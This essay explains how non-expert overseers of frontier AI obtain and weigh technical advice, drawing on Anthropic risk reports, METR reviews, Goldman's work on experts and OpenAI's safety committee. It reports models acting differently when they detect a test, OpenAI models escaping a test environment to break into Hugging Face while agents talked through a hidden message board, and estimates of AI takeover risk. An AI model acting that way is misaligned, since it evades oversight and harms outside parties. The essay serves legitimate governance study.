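# How non-expert overseers of frontier AI obtain, vet and rely on technical advisors

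## Who oversees frontier AI, and why do they need technical advisors?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions in science and law, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind that of the best model. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

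Many of the people with authority over those companies cannot test a model themselves. An overseer is a person or body with such authority, such as a board of directors, a legislature, a government institute or a regulator. An advisor is anyone whose technical judgement an overseer uses because the overseer cannot form its own. Some advisors are employees of the company. Others sit on expert panels, work as consultants, or belong to outside evaluators, organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims.

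Much of their advice rests on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model several hundred exam questions in virology, or ask it to break into a practice computer network. The results are less reliable than they look. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes tests that a model can pass by a shortcut and others whose scores do not predict how it behaves in use. In one study it cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

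A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about the dangers of its models and how well it has contained them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises one every three to six months. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, is more than sixty pages long and rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. A non-expert director can understand these claims but may not be able to judge whether the evidence supports a rating such as "somewhat likely".

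### What each overseer can decide

A board of directors is the overseer closest to the decisions, though it does not always make them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its responsible scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may release. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board approves changes to the policy, but directors and trustees must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. The company also decides for itself whether to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and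 security work could keep up.

Legislatures set general rules and rarely deal with individual model releases, but they have many proposals to consider. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, and in June two members of Congress published a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models.

A government AI institute is a state body that tests frontier models and advises ministers or officials. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has CAISSI (CAISI until 2026), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The institutes have less power over the companies than this record suggests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises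 voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. A month later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Regulators decide whether a particular company has complied with a law and what happens if it has not. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the survey of the same name. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

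### Why they cannot judge for themselves

Overseers need technical advisors partly because AI changes faster than the law. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Their example is a rule that identifies risky models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, so the rule may now miss models it was meant to cover. Even a legislator who understood the subject perfectly on the day of the vote would later need someone to point this out.

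Companies' rules and products change just as fast. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a document dated 1 September and released their successors on 9 November. A board that meets once a quarter could miss a version entirely.

Developers also hold evidence that outsiders lack. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, and they have stronger models in-house than the public can use. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model to check, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic concedes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It instead lets selected outsiders look. One of them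 is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. A legislator who reads the published version therefore gets the conclusions but only some of the reasons for them.

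Overseers could hire people who understand all this, but too few are available. Transformer reports that many already work for the companies with the greatest stake in the rules, on salaries and stock that Congress could not match, so companies brief Congress instead. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but also earns its revenue from the chip sales that Congress wants to regulate. Leaving the industry does not remove this conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing in either direction.

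### Facts, forecasts, sufficiency and recommendations

An advisor may supply a fact, a forecast, a judgement of how much evidence is enough, or a recommendation. Advisors often combine all four in one sentence, but overseers should treat each differently.

A review that METR (2026) published in May contains all of them. METR examined Anthropic's argument that the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is a question of fact that anyone with the survey returns can settle.

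The claim that "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is a forecast, so nobody can look up whether it is true. An overseer can ask about the forecaster's record on earlier questions, but someone who forecasts catastrophes has few past cases to cite.

METR agreed with the forecast but judged that the company's evidence did not establish it. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Judging whether evidence is sufficient takes technical knowledge of how surveys and tests can mislead. The overseer still has to decide how much certainty is required, so that an advisor can say whether the evidence provides it.

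A recommendation to release, delay or ban a model depends on a view about which risks are worth running and on whose behalf, which no test supplies. Anthropic's risk reports include such a view in a passage on whether the benefits justify the risks. Engineers know more than directors or ministers about how likely a failure is, but they have no special standing on how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of disaster for people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues deliberately stop short of that judgment. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless measures and waiting may leave society exposed, but they make no policy recommendations. Some recommendations, such as METR's advice to survey more people with finer answer options, look purely technical because everybody already shares the aim.

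An overseer who does not distinguish between these can miss a warning. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again endorsed the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A director who asked only whether METR agreed with the company would have heard "yes" in both May and November.

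### One release, from start to finish

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a single model offered with two levels of safeguards. The public record around the release shows where oversight depends on trust.

The company's staff test the model first. They have to assume that it behaves in tests as it will in use, which they cannot fully check. Anthropic had an automated judge score records of its behavioural tests for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 reached the score that indicates this, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

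Staff then write up their findings for the executives, who accept their judgment of what the model can and cannot do. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, the testers judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The executives can at least question the testers directly.

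Outside evaluators may depend partly on information from the developer. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 through the interface that customers' software uses, and Anthropic supplied further information in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers, which it took on trust. Reviewers who see only documents must take more on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone, so they could test its reasoning but not the facts it relied on.

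A board committee, such as the safety committee on OpenAI's board, hears about all this in a briefing. Its members trust that whoever shortened several hundred pages left out nothing that mattered. The miscounted survey answer shows how few signs of a mistake there might be. METR had non-public material as well as the report, but a director with a one-line summary would have seen an ordinary count.

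Finally the company tells a government institute. The institute may run its own tests, but it relies on the company to describe the model and to say how closely the version under test matches the one on sale. The match does not last, because companies keep adjusting models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A minister who reads the institute's paragraph on the release relies on all of these assumptions, probably without knowing it.

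### The advisor may be wrong, or may have a reason to mislead

Any of those claims can be wrong because the advisor made an honest mistake or has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other tie that gives them a reason to prefer one answer. Brundage and colleagues find both problems when companies assess themselves. Developers do not fully understand the systems they build. They are also competing on speed and for market position, which pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

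An outsider can't tell from a miscounted survey answer alone whether the error was an honest mistake or the result of bias. An advisor with a stake in the outcome can mislead an overseer with a briefing that is accurate in every sentence, by choosing which tests to show. Critics can have a stake too, since one whose funding or standing depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to find danger. When the company's interest comes to steer the overseer itself, this is called capture.

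Errors and conflicts of interest need different remedies. An overseer worried about error can look for a second expert, a repeat of the test or a record of past predictions. An overseer worried about conflicts of interest needs someone who holds no shares in the company and whose pay does not depend on the answer. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Two engineers from the same company may catch each other's mistakes while sharing the same stake in the release, and a professor with no stake may never see the data. According to Brundage and colleagues, company statements currently draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts but often lack access.

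They propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and the best current practice is at the lowest. An outside review today therefore gives an overseer some protection against a company's honest mistakes, but much less against deliberate deception.

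## How can a non-expert decide which expert to believe?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without holding any evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else holds that evidence. Since the expert knows more, deferring is sometimes rational. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, an uncomfortable word for an overseer because it suggests that a minister who follows a good advisor is merely luckier than one who follows a bad one.

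Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. A general rule of believing what one is told doesn't help, since nobody can believe both. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and no time to train. But the novice can judge the experts instead of their claims, as jurors do with eyewitnesses. Jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that might help a novice judge experts: their arguments, the verdicts of people who judge expertise, their interests and biases, their track records, and the agreement of other experts.

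Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new AI model could help a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. The company's security engineer says the model is safe to release, and an outside evaluator says it is dangerous.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman does not expect the minister to follow the technical argument. He calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists can tell whether it is true, such as a claim about how well the company's filter recognises a disguised request, and "exoteric" if anyone can check it, such as the number of days the evaluator had with the model. The minister can also watch how the exchange goes. If the evaluator answers every point the engineer makes, but the engineer never addresses the evaluator's report of getting round the filter, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the evaluator knows more.

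Performing well in a debate is a weak sign of expertise. Goldman warns that coaching can make a witness quick and fluent. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is a skilled debater too. An unanswered objection may also be a silly one, and Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that a layperson can pick out good objections. Experiments could test whether a structured debate between advisors is a better guide. Signs of bad faith are easier to use. Grundmann lists misrepresenting an opponent's view, picking only the favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. To check for misrepresentation, the minister can show the evaluator the engineer's summary of the evaluator's report and ask if it is fair.

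Goldman treats credentials as a statement by established experts that a person has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. In AI, they might be a doctorate in machine learning, several years at a leading company or a seat on a government panel. A minister who relies on credentials still has to know which established experts to trust, which is the original problem. In a long-running dispute, both sides usually have good credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the "merchants of doubt". Credentials can also become outdated. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

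A credential also covers only one field, and the hospital question involves several. A skilled designer of neural networks may know nothing about hospital networks or how criminal gangs work. Philosophers call experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field epistemic trespassers. This is likely to happen often in discussions of AI risk, because judging what a model could do to a hospital, a virus or an election requires knowledge of those subjects as well as of AI.

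An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman's rule is that if only one of two otherwise equal experts clearly has a distorting interest, the novice should trust the other more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-sponsored ones. The engineer's shares in the company therefore count against the engineer. But often both experts have something to gain, and the minister has to weigh one interest against the other. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders to keep its funding. AI safety researchers could overstate their evidence of danger in this way, and company researchers their evidence that safeguards work.

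### Track records

Goldman thinks that past performance may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, but Goldman points out that a statement only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who keeps getting such things right, especially when there were many possible answers, must know something that others don't.

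The minister could therefore look up what both advisors predicted a year ago, such as whether models would by now be able to break into a practice network unaided, or whether outsiders would defeat the company's last set of safeguards within a month. These predictions are fair tests, and overseers can score them. It is less clear whether success on them carries over to the hospital question, because somebody who forecasts test results well may not be good at forecasting crime. A warning can also change the outcome it predicts, which makes it hard to score. If the company strengthens its filter because of the evaluator's report and no attack follows, the engineer and the evaluator will both claim to have been right. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, and deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

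Even complete and accurate track records can mislead. Huang's *Track Records* simulated a community of scientists estimating how often the same biased coin lands heads. At each step, every scientist tossed the coin once, predicted the next toss and saw everyone's full record of predictions. In one version they used only their own tosses, while in another they also moved their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records. Across 600 runs, the scientists who listened to one another ended up less accurate on average, and how widely a scientist was consulted became a much poorer guide to their accuracy.

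This happened because the scientist with the best record after a few tosses had often been lucky, and the others copied that scientist's error. Their predictions then became too similar for later tosses to distinguish between them. Waiting for 50 tosses before consulting anyone helped the most, and having half the scientists choose their informants at random helped a little.

Huang's agents are scientists, and a minister who merely listens to them would not cause the herding. The minister could still be influenced by it, by consulting the people whom other researchers most admire. Frontier AI is a young field, and an advisor may have become known for one or two striking forecasts. An overseer should ask how many predictions the advisor has made, including the ones that failed.

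### When does a second opinion count?

If the evaluator's view has more supporters than the engineer's, whether the minister should go with the majority depends on how those supporters came to agree.

Suppose the minister starts with a probability of 0.30 that the model is dangerous. An advisor says "dangerous" with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is safe. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and the advisor would flag 240 of them. The advisor would also wrongly flag 140 of the 700 safe models. Of the 380 flagged models, 240 are dangerous, so one report of "dangerous" raises the minister's probability from 0.30 to 0.63.

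If a second, equally accurate advisor tested the models separately, they would flag 192 of the 240 dangerous models and 28 of the 140 safe ones. Both advisors would then have flagged 220 models, of which 192 are dangerous, so the probability that a model flagged by both is dangerous rises to 0.87. An advisor who merely repeated the first report would flag all 380 again, and the probability would stay at 0.63 even after a hundred such repetitions.

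Goldman gives a general proof. Let H be the claim that the model is dangerous, and let X and Y stand for the first and second advisors saying so. The value of the second report depends on the ratio

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

In words, this is the probability that the second advisor agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability that they agree when the first is wrong. The minister multiplies the odds of danger by this number. For the separate tester it is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For the echo it is 1, so the odds stay the same. An advisor who follows the first only 40% of the time also scores 1 if they do so equally often whether the first is right or wrong.

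Many advisors fall between these cases. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. A reviewer who works from a company's own report is in a similar position. If the reviewer catches half of the first advisor's false alarms and never overturns a correct alarm, 240 dangerous and 70 safe models remain flagged, and the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 0.77. The review is useful, but it adds less than a separate test.

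Counting the experts on each side can therefore be misleading. Imagine that five company engineers say "safe" because they have all read the same internal test, while two outsiders who ran separate tests say "dangerous". The minister would put the probability of danger below 0.01 after counting all seven opinions separately, but at 0.63 after treating the five engineers as one report. Goldman also concludes, without using numbers, that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other.

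People's opinions can also be dependent even if the people have never met. Barnett describes millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Their unanimous verdict deserves a confidence of 0.9, the same as one person's. Five laboratories that run the same public test on a model are in much the same position if the test is flawed. Barnett treats two opinions as dependent if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. By the same criterion, a consultant who polls three experts and passes on the majority view adds nothing for a minister who has already heard all three, though the consultant may well be more reliable than any one of them.

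Coady (2007) objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with an example in which sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record repeat the forecast that tomorrow will be cold. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, so their agreement is some evidence that this forecaster deserves belief.

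The calculation above leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the minister already knows how reliable the first advisor is. Suppose the first advisor is equally likely to be as good as described or no better than a coin toss. A report of "dangerous" then raises the probability of danger only from 0.30 to 0.44. A second person, who has tested nothing, looks into the first advisor's past work and endorses the report. If this person would endorse nine in ten good advisors and three in ten useless ones, the probability rises to 0.53. The endorsement has a value of about 1.4 on Goldman's own ratio, because someone who checks advisors will agree more often with those who are right.

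Barnett accepts that a follower who has vetted an expert gives us some evidence, but argues that it comes from the favourable assessment and not from repeating the expert's opinion. If the student had vetted the classmate and then missed the exam through illness, we would have just as much reason to trust the classmate's answer. This seems right. It is consistent with Goldman's arithmetic, but it shows that the rule "dependent opinions add nothing" is too crude. The minister should ask a second advisor whether they checked the model, the first advisor's reasoning, the first advisor's record, or nothing.

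Grundmann gives consensus a larger role. Laypeople need to know who the experts are before they can look for agreement among them, so Grundmann starts from science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits trained people, is open to rival views, lets them compete openly and rewards rigour. A layperson can then treat its members as minimally competent and follow the view on which they agree, but should stop deferring as soon as there is evidence that science isn't working this way. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, because outsiders often lack the evidence needed to find a company's errors. Agreement about published research deserves more weight than agreement about an unreleased model that few of those agreeing have examined.

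### Does it take an expert to use these tests?

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at, but doubts that novices can use them to work out whom to trust. Independence is hard to judge, for example, because scientists rely on each other all the time. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. Some of this deference is healthy and some is herding, but the healthy amount differs between fields, so telling them apart takes detailed knowledge of the field. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and a novice has no way to examine the charge. Similarly, a minister who learned that most AI safety researchers had read the same few papers could not tell whether their agreement was herding.

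Levy makes the same case against the other sources and then compares the novice with the epistemic trespasser. We distrust a physicist who relies on their own reading of the evidence to overrule epidemiologists. We should also distrust a novice who decides that one epidemiologist's funding is more corrupting than another's, or that one's record is more relevant, because those judgments also take expertise and the novice has less training than the physicist.

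According to Levy, people in practice extend trust they already have. A director who trusts the company's scientists will trust the outsiders those scientists respect, while a campaigner who distrusts the company will trust different outsiders. Both check credentials and look for conflicts of interest, and both find their initial trust confirmed. The checks help mainly those who started with good sources. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, also object that Goldman's novice is competent and unbiased, whereas real people are readier to accept a message that fits what they already believe. This probably applies to a director who hopes to launch a product this month.

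Levy would give up on advising novices and improve their surroundings instead. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers, government rules, trade associations and stock exchanges took over much of the role of personal reputation. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. Levy admits that this is hard without giving governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

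The argument shows that novices cannot reliably pick the right side of a bitter dispute by using Goldman's list. Goldman did not claim that they could. He called his conclusion "decidedly mixed", offered no algorithm and said that novices would often have no good reason to go with the majority. Levy grants that laypeople's trust in experts has some basis and that reminders to check funding or credentials are sometimes useful.

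Levy's examples are mostly ordinary citizens facing long public disputes over vaccines or the climate, but an overseer often has powers that a citizen lacks. A board can require both advisors to say who ran each test, which version of the model they tested and who paid for it. A ministry can pay for another test, or record both advisors' predictions and check them six months later. A non-expert can check most of the answers without specialist knowledge. Levy argues that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it by now. That is plausible for climate change but much weaker for a model released last week, because nobody has yet asked these questions about it.

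An overseer can therefore still use Goldman's list to catch gross failures, such as five reports that all derive from one, an undisclosed shareholding or a string of failed predictions. Levy is right about the finer judgements, such as how far two partly overlapping tests should count as separate, or whether skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting attacks. For these, the overseer must trust another expert, so it matters a great deal who appointed that expert and on what terms.

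### Acting without knowing who is right

The minister only has to decide whether to delay the release, not who is right. Suppose that delay is sure to cause some loss, and that it would completely prevent the harm if the model is dangerous. Delay is then the better choice whenever the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the loss from delay.

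If the minister who began with a 0.30 probability of danger has heard from only one advisor, and that advisor says "safe", the probability falls to 0.097. This is because the advisor would call 620 of 1,000 models safe, and 60 of those would be dangerous. Delay is still the right choice if the harm would be more than about ten times as bad as the delay. If delay would prevent only half of the harm, the harm would have to be more than about twenty times as bad.

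| What the minister has heard | Probability of danger | Delay if the harm would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 3.3 times the delay |
| One "safe" report | 0.097 | 10 times |
| One "safe" report and any number of repetitions | 0.097 | 10 times |
| Two independent "safe" reports | 0.026 | 38 times |
| Three independent "safe" reports | 0.007 | 150 times |

A minister who thinks an attack on hospitals would be a hundred times worse than a delay should hold the model back after two independent "safe" reports and release it after three. The five engineers who had all read the same test would not be enough. A minister who mistook them for five independent advisors would put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 0.0004 and release it. The figure of a hundred is the minister's own value judgement. The starting probability of 0.30 is open to dispute, and a minister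 who began much lower would need fewer "safe" reports.

By the same calculation, the advisor's reliability can change the decision only when the harm would be between roughly three and ten times the cost of delay. An advisor who would say "safe" whatever the facts leaves the probability at 0.30. If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of delay, the minister should delay however reliable this single report is. If it would be only twice the cost, the minister should release, again regardless of the report's reliability.

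## Who advises the boards of AI companies?

Most of what a director knows about an AI company's models comes from the company's own managers, who choose what goes into the briefing. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to a press account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the board was also alarmed to learn that Altman had agreed to resign if two colleagues both asked him to, in effect appointing a shadow board.

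Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety. The new board still had to decide how to find out whether the company's models were safe.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, led it (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees also sat on it as technical and policy experts, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of safety systems. Most of the committee's expertise therefore came from the people whose work it was reviewing. OpenAI promised to consult outsiders too, but the two it named, Rob Joyce and John Carlin,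 were former cybersecurity officials, and Joyce already advised the company.

The review led OpenAI to make the committee an independent oversight committee of the board that September, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Along with the full board, it had the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and can read an evaluation without help. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Kolter also has commercial ties to the field as a founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, according to the host's introduction in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*.

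Until October 2025 OpenAI could have changed all this on its own. That month it reorganised into a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the Foundation's stake at about 26%, worth $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. Several concerned the committee:

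- It stays with the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but may attend all that board's meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive.
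- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

The full list is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

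Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but he declined to say whether it had ever used them (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, quotes his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore has real power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

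### Who briefs the committee?

Company leaders brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and the committee also meets people from the safety and security teams. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, covered separate groups for evaluations, alignment, catastrophic risks and the rules that models should follow. The committee's few part-time directors have to interpret the work of all these people.

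OpenAI's nonprofit appears to have no staff of its own to help it oversee the company. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone for this work, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee has no published budget. Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

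The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, what it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is a strong term on paper, but the agreement that implements it is not public. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a dispute. An employee on loan can explain one of the company's tests to the committee, but still has a career, and perhaps shares, at the company.

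The Foundation could probably afford independent advisors. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. A team of 20 specialists at $1 million each would cost at most 2% of that planned spending.

The attorneys general took more care over their own advice, though not over advice about AI. Delaware's retained independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the restructuring. Under the memorandum, California's may hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review certain corporate changes, such as a new owner or mission, and not to review a disputed model release. The memorandum also records that the state was "solely relying" on information and promises from OpenAI.

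An attack in July 2026 showed that a committee in this position can miss a danger if managers, however honest, do not recognise it themselves. OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain recounts that separate AI agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May, and that an OpenAI team noticed but did not understand what it meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation.

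The staff who might have warned the committee were also being moved around. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, the third safety group it had dismantled, and that its head of safety left in July. Employees can approach the committee themselves. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, did so in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but by then OpenAI had dismissed them and they no longer had access to its systems. Outside evaluators could be a better second source. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They would help the committee most if they reported to it directly rather than through management.

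### Paul Christiano's two roles

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, who needs little help with the technical material, joined the committee. He led OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, and served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the US government's AI institute in 2024. He is now also a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

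He also kept a government job as a senior technical advisor at the institute. The OpenAI Foundation said in a one-sentence footnote to its announcement that in that job he will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from evaluations matters because a government test of a Google or Anthropic model could help or hurt a competitor of the company he now oversees.

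The recusal limits only what Christiano does for the government. The footnote has no matching rule for his work at OpenAI, where the committee might discuss a dispute with the institute. He might also know something about a rival's unreleased model from his official work, though government secrecy rules presumably cover that case. It is also unclear whether a proposed standard for the whole industry counts as an OpenAI matter, or who would decide.

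The main argument for the appointment is that Kolter had been the committee's only machine learning researcher, so nobody else on it could catch his mistakes. Eminent directors from other fields are a poor substitute for a second expert, as investors in the blood-testing company Theranos learned. Christiano also owes no duty to the company's shareholders, because he sits only on the nonprofit's board, and he says he holds no OpenAI shares. Delaware had required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and his appointment appears to meet that requirement. California's memorandum calls for one "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already serving in October 2025.

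In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year. By November he was saying that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

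The objections are partly about what the government loses. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports suspicions that AI companies hire officials to gain influence over regulation, and lists several other recent moves from government to OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano had designed and run the government's tests of advanced models. A recusal from all evaluations protects those tests from his conflict of interest, but it also deprives the government of someone unusually good at them.

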